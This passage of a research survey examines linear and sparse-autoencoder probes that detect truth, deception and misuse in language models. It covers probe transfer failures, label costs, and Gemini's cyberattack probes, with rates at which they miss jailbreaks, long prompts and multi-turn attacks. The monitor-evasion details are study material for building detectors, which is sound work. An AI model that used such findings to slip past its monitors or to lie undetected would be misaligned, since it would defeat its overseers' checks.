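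### The same facts in another setting

Poulis and colleagues showed with counting tasks that a change of domain need not involve new facts. They also found that probes trained on plain statements about cities lost much of their accuracy at certain layers when the prompt included a request for a verdict.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, placed simple true and false statements in short conversations. In two 8-billion-parameter models, probes fitted on the bare statements worked quite well when the conversation ended with the statement, but very poorly when small talk followed it. Probes fitted on short conversations also failed on the longer ones.

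Transfer to the longer format is probably poor because the probe uses the hidden state at the last token, which mostly reflects the small talk when the text ends with it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens added a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to check the conversation for lies, and transfer to the longer format improved greatly. A control phrase about counting letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from ending every text the same way. The lie-checking phrase slightly reduced transfer between the short formats.

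Unlike the remedies for the failures between tasks, this one needs no new truth labels. It still needs unlabelled examples, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the hidden states separately for every format and topic, and a single new conversation would not provide enough data for that.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests existing probes on answers that models gave while playing characters who reject established facts, such as flat-earthers. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated these false answers well from the same model's ordinary, correct ones. But only the false answers followed a role-play prompt, so a probe could separate the two sets by detecting the prompt. When the correct and false answers both followed the same role-play prompt, several probes did much worse, and some fell below chance.

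Further tests pointed to concepts that correlated with truth in the training data, such as how probable an answer was or whether it followed instructions. In a test where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one followed it, nearly every existing probe scored the wrong answer higher. The paper's own probe scored 0.976 with the shared role-play prompt. It was trained on simple facts and on questions for which the prompt called for the wrong answer, so that truth no longer correlated with following instructions. None of its training examples came from the role-play dataset, so in this case better-chosen labels from a simple domain substituted for labels from the target domain. The list of misleading concepts is probably incomplete, because one older probe passed all three of the paper's tests on Gemma 4 31B but scored only 0.17 with the shared prompt.

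The paper also defines a lie differently from Ying and colleagues. It labels an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role, so a false claim the model makes while playing a flat-earther is a lie. For the dishonest prompt, Ying and colleagues label the false statement as the honest one because the user expects it. In such cases, no probe could satisfy both definitions, however much training data it had.

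## Sparse autoencoders compared with plain probes

When a linear probe fails in a new domain, it has often learned cues that correlate with truth only in its training data. Sparse autoencoders looked like a remedy because, if some latents match concepts the language model uses, a classifier that reads only a few of them might pick up fewer such cues and transfer better. It might also need fewer labels. A dense probe, which reads the whole hidden state, fits 3,584 weights in Gemma 2 9B, whereas a probe on 16 latents fits only 16 once the labels have been used to select those latents.

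SAEs are known to drop part of every hidden state, so SAE probes are worthwhile only if the benefit of using a few meaningful latents exceeds that loss.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for which they collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Many cover factual questions, such as whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a place is in Italy, or whether an answer to a science question is right. Others concern grammar, spam, emotions or programming languages.

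For each text, they took the hidden state at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and ran it through a Gemma Scope SAE. They kept the k latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, with k set to 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents. Five comparison methods, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network, used the original hidden state.

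Anyone who trains many probes and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who has a "quiver" of methods and cannot see the test data. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method with the highest validation AUROC and receives its test score. The researchers ran this with the five rival methods alone, then with SAE probes added. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. With SAE probes added, the practitioner picks the SAE probe over logistic regression and scores 0.02 lower in the test.

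| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | up to 1,024 examples | quiver | slight loss from adding SAE probes |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | quiver | no gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | quiver | no gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% flipped at random | logistic regression against one SAE probe | no gain |
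| Shifted test data | eight datasets | logistic regression against one SAE probe | logistic regression better |

With ample data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 datasets. This is unsurprising, since a dense probe with enough examples can learn a good direction without an SAE. The result for scarce data matters more, because reading a few latents should have helped there.

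The quiver is an imprecise test when labels are very scarce. With ten examples, validation scores are so noisy that the choice between methods is close to random, which dilutes any advantage one method has. But Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the methods directly, without the quiver, and SAE probes still did worse on average. Within the quiver, the practitioner did pick SAE probes, for as many as 40 datasets in some conditions.

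Choosing latents by their average activation may have slightly hurt the SAE probes' performance, since it can favour latents that activate rarely but very strongly. Converting activations to on-or-off values should limit this problem, but it didn't help significantly.

Probes on 128 latents did better than probes on 16, and SAEs with more active latents per token produced better probes than sparser SAEs. Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones had slightly higher probe scores, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

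Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead authors, describe in a post how early wins for SAEs kept disappearing. They first thought SAE probes were better on very noisy datasets, but they had been picking the best method by its test score. When they picked by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell which method would win.

Researchers at Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes outperformed dense probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. However, the dense probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added a dense probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%, or about five datasets, because much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

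### Text unlike the training data

A meaningful latent can still transfer badly to shifted data. In one test, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English text but did not indicate that the latent would fail in French.

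They also checked whether the SAE probes had relied on irrelevant latents. For three tasks with poor transfer, they had another language model rank the top eight latents by relevance and then removed the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the probes had lost when the data shifted. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant latents that did not work on the new text.

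Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar outcome in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests rather than a fact, so the scores are weak evidence about truth probes, but the study tests transfer carefully. They trained on 4,046 requests, validated on 1,014, and tested on another 3,850 that came from different sources and disguised the intent in different ways. A dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new kinds of request.

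No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on roughly 5 to 20 latents were almost perfect on familiar requests but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The SAEs had learned mostly from ordinary text, so the team trained them further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

To measure what the SAE had lost, they also fitted dense probes to its reconstructions of the hidden states. On familiar requests, the AUROC fell by less than 0.002. On the new requests, it fell by 0.048, or 0.039 after the extra training. Tests on familiar data can therefore hide most of the damage, perhaps because several cues in that data point to the same answer and a probe can do without any one of them.

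The earlier example of hidden states with three entries helps explain why a sparse probe can transfer worse than a dense one. The dense probe fitted on domain A gave most of its weight to A's own cue and some to the general one, and scored 0.67 on domain B. Suppose an SAE has turned each entry into a clean latent. The single best latent on A is then the one for A's own cue, which scores 1.00 on A and 0.50 on B. A sparse probe that uses only this latent loses the weak signal that transfers. Smith and colleagues note that misleading cues may have latents just as clean as those for the concept itself, so making a probe sparse would not favor the right ones.

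They also consider that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAEs may not have learned the concepts needed. Their results don't show which explanation is right. Because of this study and other groups' negative results, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though they still expect SAEs to be useful in some situations.

### What random dictionaries can do

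An SAE probe might also do well only because some of its many latents happen to match the label. Korznikov and colleagues measured the size of this effect by training SAEs in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. One version fixed the decoder directions, and another let them move only slightly. A third fixed the encoder weights, so that training could adjust when a latent switches on but not the pattern it responds to.

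They then looked for the latents that best predicted properties such as a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news story. The table shows the accuracy for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

| SAE | Best single latent | Best five latents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Random decoder | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.66 | 0.72 |
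| Random encoder | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise the comparison of 0.69 with 0.72, but the encoder in that version could still learn. The random encoder is the stricter control because the encoder determines what each latent responds to. Its best latent scored 14 points above chance, compared with 22 for the fully trained SAE. Random patterns thus account for more than half of the best latent's margin above chance, and training accounts for the rest.

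Korznikov and colleagues say that the random versions "match" trained SAEs, which is somewhat too strong. Across the models and layers they tested, the trained SAE's best latent was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons. The properties were also easy to detect, because topic and language account for much of the variation between hidden states and a random direction will often pick them up. Truth can account for 1% or less of that variation, as Poulis and colleagues found for arithmetic, so random latents would probably be worse at detecting it.

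In another test, which does involve facts, they replaced some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. The score for clean edits was 0.73 with nearly random decoder directions and 0.72 with a fully trained SAE. Labelled examples determine which latents to swap in this test, and that supervision may account for most of the score.

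In a test on artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but only TopK recovered more than a tenth of the true features. In an easier version, in which every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the similar BatchTopK design recovered 3 out of 3,200. TopK had no such advantage on real hidden states, where versions with random parts again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

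Explained variance can also be misleading because, in many models, nearly all the variation between hidden states lies along one direction, which comes from a few extremely large entries (Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most facts would have to be.

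Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs repeatedly from different random starting weights and ranked the latents by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they were removed. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents had no close counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. A factual latent found in one SAE may therefore be missing from another. The problem was much smaller in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where 87% and 92% of the top latents recurred, so it is unlikely to explain why SAE probes performed worse than dense ones on Gemma 2.

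### Results more favourable to SAEs

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that SAE features detect factual errors better than probes on hidden states. They selected 100 latents from layers 23 to 35 of Gemma 2 9B, ranking them by how far each pushed the model's output towards the wrong answer and away from the right one. They then trained a logistic regression on 1,260 labelled examples from HaluEval and tested it on other HaluEval examples and on TriviaQA.

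| Method | Input | HaluEval AUROC | TriviaQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | hidden state at layer 35 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Neural network | hidden states from six layers | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| HalluSAE | 100 latents from 13 layers | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The comparison is not a fair test of SAE features, because the linear probe could use only the last of the 13 layers from which HalluSAE drew its latents. The choice of layers made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues took their 100 latents from the last 13 layers of the model instead, the HaluEval score fell from 0.93 to 0.88, and with the first 13 layers it fell to 0.81. The neural network used several layers, but it had about 11 million weights and only 1,260 examples to fit them. The study lacks the obvious baseline, a linear probe on HalluSAE's 13 layers with a well-chosen penalty. On TriviaQA, which tests transfer, HalluSAE's lead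 over the neural network was only 0.015.

Linear probes can score far higher than 0.79 on HaluEval. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on the benchmark's question-answering part, using the best layer of each model. A tuned probe probably wouldn't have reached that figure in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because they labelled answers that Gemma had given, and HaluEval's prewritten answers are easier to tell apart than a model's own. HalluSAE may still be a good detector, but its results don't show that the SAE is the reason.

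Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran a better-matched test in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained the same probes on the layer 31 hidden states of Gemma 2 27B and on the SAE latents for those states, using 1,000 conversations that contained various kinds of lie. They tested the probes on other kinds of lie, so the target was deception rather than factual truth. Ordinary logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.50 on hidden states and 0.48 on latents, so neither version transferred to the new kinds of lie.

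They also read the hidden state after a follow-up question about whether the last reply had been deceptive. In this setup, they trained one set of probes on the 1,000 conversations. They trained another set on half of each test set and scored those probes on the other half.

| Test set | Trained on other lies: hidden states | Trained on other lies: latents | Trained on same kind: hidden states | Trained on same kind: latents |
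|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Switching to labels from the same kind of lie raised the average by about 0.27, far more than the change of about 0.01 from switching from hidden states to SAE latents. The study covers one model and one layer, and Moustafa and colleagues did not test the small differences for significance. Their SAE probes used all 131,072 latents, so the results show that the SAE preserved the signal, but not whether a few latents would have done better.

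### Finding flaws in labelled data

SAEs are more clearly useful for checking training data. Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. One of the latents that best separated the two sets was for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes they compared, so the dense probe's near-perfect transfer was partly due to the SAE. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

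Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a latent that responded to full stops and other punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often ended in a space. For headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, the best latent responded to strings of numbers and scored 0.78. A dense probe could have learned either cue without anyone noticing.

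They also used a latent to find wrong labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent was active on many plainly ungrammatical sentences that CoLA labels grammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from CoLA's in 25% of cases. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent matched the majority label more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and much more often than logistic regression on hidden states.

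On the full set of sentences, however, all three had about the same accuracy against the new verdicts, so the SAE latent must have made more mistakes than the other two on the undisputed sentences. A probe trained on faulty labels tends to repeat their errors, whereas the labels were used only to select the latent. This makes the latent useful for finding suspicious labels, even if it is no better as a classifier.

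Dense probes can reveal the same flaws, but with more effort. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it scored punctuation highest. Subhash and Josh still found SAEs considerably easier to use for this work, because public tools already describe many latents. They also suspect that the check on dense probes would miss a misleading cue that is only the second or third strongest, since a dense probe combines all its cues into one score.

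The automatic descriptions of latents need checking. The best latent for whether a place is in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone choosing latents by description to use fewer labels would have missed it.

### Splitting a truth probe into latents

An SAE can also help to diagnose a probe that someone has already trained. Because the SAE rebuilds a hidden state h as a sum of latent directions dᵢ with activations zᵢ, the probe's score splits into one part for each latent:

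w · h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (w · dᵢ)

A latent with an activation of 5 and a product w · dᵢ of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score, while an inactive latent adds nothing, even if its product is 0.9. The rest of the score comes from the constant term and the SAE's reconstruction error.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this to the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used the hidden states just before its answer, at layer 20, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked 16,384 latents by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how much a small change in the latent affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200.

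The researchers then removed groups of latents from the hidden states and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it.

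The 27% figure is for 54 shared latents, and with 16 it was 13%. The gap also narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half. In that test, removing shared latents flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only latents flipped 8.5%. The order of the groups stayed the same in every repetition.

A further comparison favors the probe more than the paper's title does. Alignment alone ignores how strongly a latent is active, so Tiwari and colleagues also selected latents by their contribution to the probe's score, which reflects both alignment and activation.

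| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 latents high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% |

The latents that contribute most of the probe's score thus affect the model's answers about as much as the whole probe direction does. In this setting, the probe detects something the model uses. The weak results came from ranking latents by their alignment with the probe direction without considering how active they were.

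With 16 shared latents removed, the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the model did not return to honesty. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The removed latents seem to have pushed the model towards "True" regardless of the facts. These results come from one model, one layer and one kind of prompt, and Tiwari and colleagues did not test whether a probe restricted to the shared latents would transfer better to new domains.

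This kind of diagnosis is less reliable for an ordinary logistic regression probe. Tiwari and colleagues fitted such probes with penalties of different strengths, and their accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%. But only about 4 of the 30 latents with the largest weights were the same under the strongest penalty as with no penalty.

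## How many labels are needed, and what that means for scale

Sparse autoencoders have not removed the need for labelled examples from the target domain. For both probes and sparse autoencoders, the number of labels needed depends on how many kinds of example must be labelled separately and how many labels each kind needs. A thousand labels could cover trivia and arithmetic with 500 examples each, or 50 subjects with 20 examples each.

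### Learning curves for three monitoring tasks

A learning curve shows how a probe's score changes as the number of training examples grows. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured learning curves for probes that monitor conversations. The probes detect whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, or whether a reply follows the user's instruction. None of them detects whether a statement is true. The closest task is one part of the instruction task, in which the reply should agree with a supplied health document, but some of those prompts tell the model to assume the document is wrong.

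Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by four language models, with eight random draws at each size, and tested them on 6,462 other conversations in 14 sets. A general prompt gave the writing models a definition and one example, and a detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test data. The main probe read layer 32 of Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the AUROC with detailed prompts, averaged over the four writing models. A curve saturates at the size after which no further doubling adds more than 0.01 to the AUROC.

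| Task | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples | Saturation point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 110–170 |
| Harm | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 110–350 |
| Instructions | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 350 to over 590 |

The order of the tasks was the same on three smaller models, although the probes' scores were lower there.

To compare curves of different heights, Checkervarty fitted each one with

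A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where n is the number of examples, L the starting score, U the level the curve approaches and k its steepness. The remaining number, m, is the half-gain size, at which the probe has made half of its total gain. Its median was 22 for high stakes and for harm, and 164 for instructions. If L is 0.5, U is 0.9 and k is 1, then 80 examples give a score of 0.81 when m is 22 but only 0.63 when m is 164. Half the gain is also well short of a finished probe. With the same steepness, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times the half-gain size.

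The task and the test set together accounted for 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size, while the writing model, the probed model and the prompt accounted for less than 10%. But individual estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves that rose at all.

The example counts also leave out the real labelled conversations that were used to decide when to stop training each probe, which numbered between 290 and 1,908 depending on the task. Without these conversations, a probe trained on 80 synthetic examples might do worse.

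### How far one kind covers another

The instruction task has six test sets, each with a different kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless question or repeating the answer to an earlier one. The other two tasks have four each. To test whether the instruction task needs more data simply because it has more kinds of failure, Checkervarty trained probes for each test set on examples of that set's kind, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without that kind. The last column below shows how well a probe trained on one kind scored on the others.

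| Task and examples | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | Share of gain without own kind | AUROC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, synthetic | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| High stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harm, synthetic | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harm, real | 9 | 20 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Instructions, synthetic | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Instructions, real | 17 | 75 | 51% | 0.59 |

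Within one kind of example, the three tasks need similar amounts of data, and 7 to 11 synthetic examples give half the gain. The tasks differ mainly in how well one kind substitutes for another. For high stakes, training on a medical dialogue improves the probe on chatbot conversations almost as much as training on another chatbot conversation would. For instructions, most of the training mixture helps little on any one test set. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap between instructions and the other tasks to this lack of coverage when the examples are synthetic, and 66% when they are real.

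These measurements lead to a rule for planning how much data to collect. If there are K kinds, and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of T on the others, the mixture needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. R is 1 when one kind covers everything (T = 1) and K when transfer is no better than chance (T = 0.5). The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples, but on only 8 of 13 with synthetic ones. Since the ordering of tasks rests on just three tasks, the method of measuring coverage is likely to carry over to factual probes better than the numbers are.

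More synthetic data did not make up for lower quality. On the instruction task, 590 synthetic examples gave an average AUROC of 0.71 with the general prompt and 0.84 with the detailed one, while 300 real examples gave 0.97. The real examples came from the same sources as the test sets and may share quirks with them, so their advantage could be smaller in deployment.

### Depth and breadth in probes for truth

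Detecting truth in simple statements resembles the high-stakes task, since a probe that Ying and colleagues trained on definitions worked almost perfectly on empirical facts. Across trivia, medicine and mathematics, detecting truth looks more like the instruction task, because Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probes did little better than guessing on whichever subject they left out of training.

Liu and colleagues tested depth directly. Probes trained on 10 examples from each dataset were about as accurate on unseen tasks as probes trained on up to 800. With 41 datasets, that is 410 labels instead of as many as 32,800. (Their usual procedure also used 100 validation examples per dataset to choose attention heads, which adds 4,100 labels.)

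However, this comparison covers only tasks that were missing from the training data. More trivia questions don't give a probe information specific to news summaries, so adding labels from each training dataset would probably make little difference on such tasks. The result does not show that 10 labels are enough when they come from the dataset on which the probe will be used.

In another of their experiments, adding the other datasets from the same task to the training data raised the logistic regression probe's average accuracy by only about 2 points, while adding the target dataset as well raised it by almost 8 more. For XSum, one of the two sets of news summaries, the first step added under 2 points and the second about 25. Labels for the other news dataset could therefore barely substitute for XSum's own, although part of the larger gain may come from quirks of XSum's examples.

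A single dataset can also provide breadth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that probes trained on word definitions transferred better than probes trained on the locations of cities, and attributes this to the wider range of topics among the definitions.

The most useful figure for a model's own short answers comes from Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe for hidden knowledge did nearly as well with 250 training questions for each of four relations as with 500. Training a separate probe for each relation led to similar conclusions, so sharing labels between relations was not essential. They do not report results for much smaller samples or for a relation missing from the training data.

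Longer texts seem to need far more labels. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes for unsupported claims did much better with about 15,000 labelled responses than in a preliminary test with 5,000. Buckmann and colleagues, however, needed only a few dozen labels for economic statistics. A few hundred labels per domain is therefore a reasonable number to plan for with short factual answers, but not with every kind of text.

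### The scaling argument

The transfer results are the first argument against using these tools at scale, because they imply that a probe needs new labels for every domain its existing labels don't cover. If the labels record whether a model's own answers are correct, a team has to collect them again for each model. The team also has to fit a new probe for each new layer or model version. For some questions nobody can supply reliable labels, and these are often the questions where a probe would be most valuable.

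Suppose a company wants to check four models in 50 domains, and that a domain needs 250 questions with one graded answer each. If no domain covers another, the company needs 50 × 250 × 4 = 50,000 graded answers. If one domain covers all the others, it needs 250 × 4 = 1,000. Checkervarty's rule gives a rough idea of what lies between:

| Average AUROC on other domains | Multiplier R | Graded answers |
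|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.98 | 3.0 | 2,960 |
| 0.80 | 20.6 | 20,600 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50,000 |

The two middle rows apply the rule well beyond the four and six kinds for which Checkervarty tested it. They still suggest that transfer must be almost perfect for the saving to be very large. Even an AUROC of 0.80 on other domains saves only about 60% of the labels.

Even with perfect transfer, the company would need more than 1,000 labels, because it would have to check that transfer works. Testing each model on 100 graded answers per domain would take another 20,000 labels. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and a true AUROC of 0.90, each test would have a standard error of about 0.03. The tests raise the total from between 1,000 and 50,000 labels to between 21,000 and 70,000. The company could use fewer labels by testing only a sample of domains, but it might miss one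 where the probe fails.

At two minutes per answer, grading 50,000 answers takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. A large company could easily afford that, but a small research group might not. Grading is a much bigger obstacle when it requires scarce experts or when experts disagree.

### Cheaper labels

Another language model can do much of the grading. Gekhman and colleagues had Qwen2.5 14B compare each answer with a reference answer from Wikidata, and checked 1,080 of its grades by hand. The model missed almost no right answers, whereas exact string matching found only 19–40% of them. Depending on the relation, 91–100% of the answers the model accepted were right. These figures are more informative than its estimated accuracy of over 99%. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so a grader that rejected everything would have been 98% accurate.

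This works because the grader has a reference answer. Without one, the grader has to rely on its stored knowledge or look the fact up, and the company could then use the grader directly instead of training a probe. The probe would still take less compute to run, which matters if there are millions of answers to check, but it would probably reproduce many of the grader's mistakes.

Language models can also write the training examples. For factual probes, the main difficulty is producing good wrong answers, because invented ones are often text that the probed model would be unlikely to generate. Gekhman and colleagues instead sampled 200 more answers to each training question from that model, at a setting that makes unusual answers more likely, and picked a wrong one. This takes computing time but little human effort. It needs a reference answer for every question, and the team has to repeat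 it for each model.

Public databases can supply reference answers in large numbers, but only for certain facts. Gekhman and colleagues judged only five of 24 types of Wikidata question to be both hard to guess and clear about what counts as the answer. There are few capital cities to guess from, for example, and "Where was she born?" can be answered with a city or a country. A database therefore makes it easier to add labels for one type of question than to cover more types. A probe trained on recorded facts is useful when it also works on unrecorded facts of the same kind, as it did for the counties Buckmann and colleagues studied, because the recorded facts can be looked up without a probe.

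### Reusing labels

The need to refit probes for each layer and model is the weakest part of the argument that they scale poorly. The same labels work for every layer, and fitting a logistic regression takes seconds once the hidden states are available. Labels for fixed statements, such as "Paris is in France", can also be reused for other models.

Labels for a model's own answers are harder to reuse, but a separate observer model can read the answers of all four models. Rathmayr and colleagues found that a probe on an observer model performed only slightly worse on RAGTruth when one model's responses were left out of training. If the same held in all 50 domains, the upper figure would fall from 50,000 labels to 12,500. This result is less plausible for facts that the observer would have to recall.

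A probe may even work after a model update without being refitted. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to judge whether answers were correct, then applied their old probe to the new version. Accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 69% to 75%. But this is the kind of update most likely to help a truth probe. An ordinary update might move or weaken the relevant direction.

Joint training spreads the labelling work over many domains, but the labels must still cover a broad range. Liu and colleagues got better results by using the same labels to fine-tune the whole model, which reached 77.7% on unseen tasks. With only one training task, fine-tuning did worse than the probe. A team that has already labelled many domains might therefore do better to train a separate checking model, if it has the resources to run one.

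### A probe in deployment

Google uses probes in publicly available versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that informed this deployment. These probes detect misuse rather than truth, but the tests show how a well-funded probe performs when its inputs change.

The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless requests that resemble them, and the team generated the conversations synthetically. The table shows the share of attacks each probe missed.

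| Probe | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The probe in the last row does this within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window score, so the rest of a long document can't dilute the signal from a short attack. It handled very long prompts after training only on shorter ones. Training on long prompts also worked but took 22 times as much computing.

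A shortage of labels therefore did not cause the failure on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues could make long test examples without new labelling by placing known attacks next to large amounts of code. Someone building a factual probe could do the same with known false claims and long documents, if the surrounding text does not change whether the claims are true.

Multi-turn conversations remained difficult even though the training data included them. The probe in the last row also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both training data from diverse sources and a suitable design, which fits Checkervarty's results for the instruction task.

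The probe classifies the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. A fact-checking system could similarly pass uncertain claims to a model with web search. It would still need labels to set the cut-offs for uncertainty, and it would miss any false claims that the probe scored as clearly true.

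### Training on easy questions, testing on hard ones

None of these savings helps with questions whose answers people cannot check. One proposal is to train a probe on easy questions and hope that it works on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt mentioned "Bob".

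They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with "Alice" in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with "Bob". A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes. The best method compared the hidden states for the two possible answers to each question. It reached an average AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob's labels and a ceiling of 0.87 for one trained with correct labels on Alice's hard questions. That is about three-quarters of the possible improvement:

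(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

The share ranged across datasets from 0.92 for judging which hemisphere a city is in to 0.40 for science questions. For capitals and authors, the floor and ceiling were too close together for the measure to mean much. The choice of layer also mattered, because probes on late layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which the probe came close to its best score on easy questions, which requires no labels for hard questions.

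These results are encouraging, but the hard questions were only modestly harder than the easy ones. Both groups had the same format and subject, and a harder question involved something like a smaller city or a larger number. Fine-tuning on correct answers may also have made the model represent easy and hard questions more alike. The probes used up to 4,000 training examples, so the method avoided the need for hard labels but did not reduce the total number of labels. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not use questions that defeat human experts, because they would have no answers to score the probes against.

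Transfer was much worse when harder questions required a different operation. In the counting tasks of Poulis and colleagues, for example, probes trained on other tasks did poorly with all five prompt formats tested.

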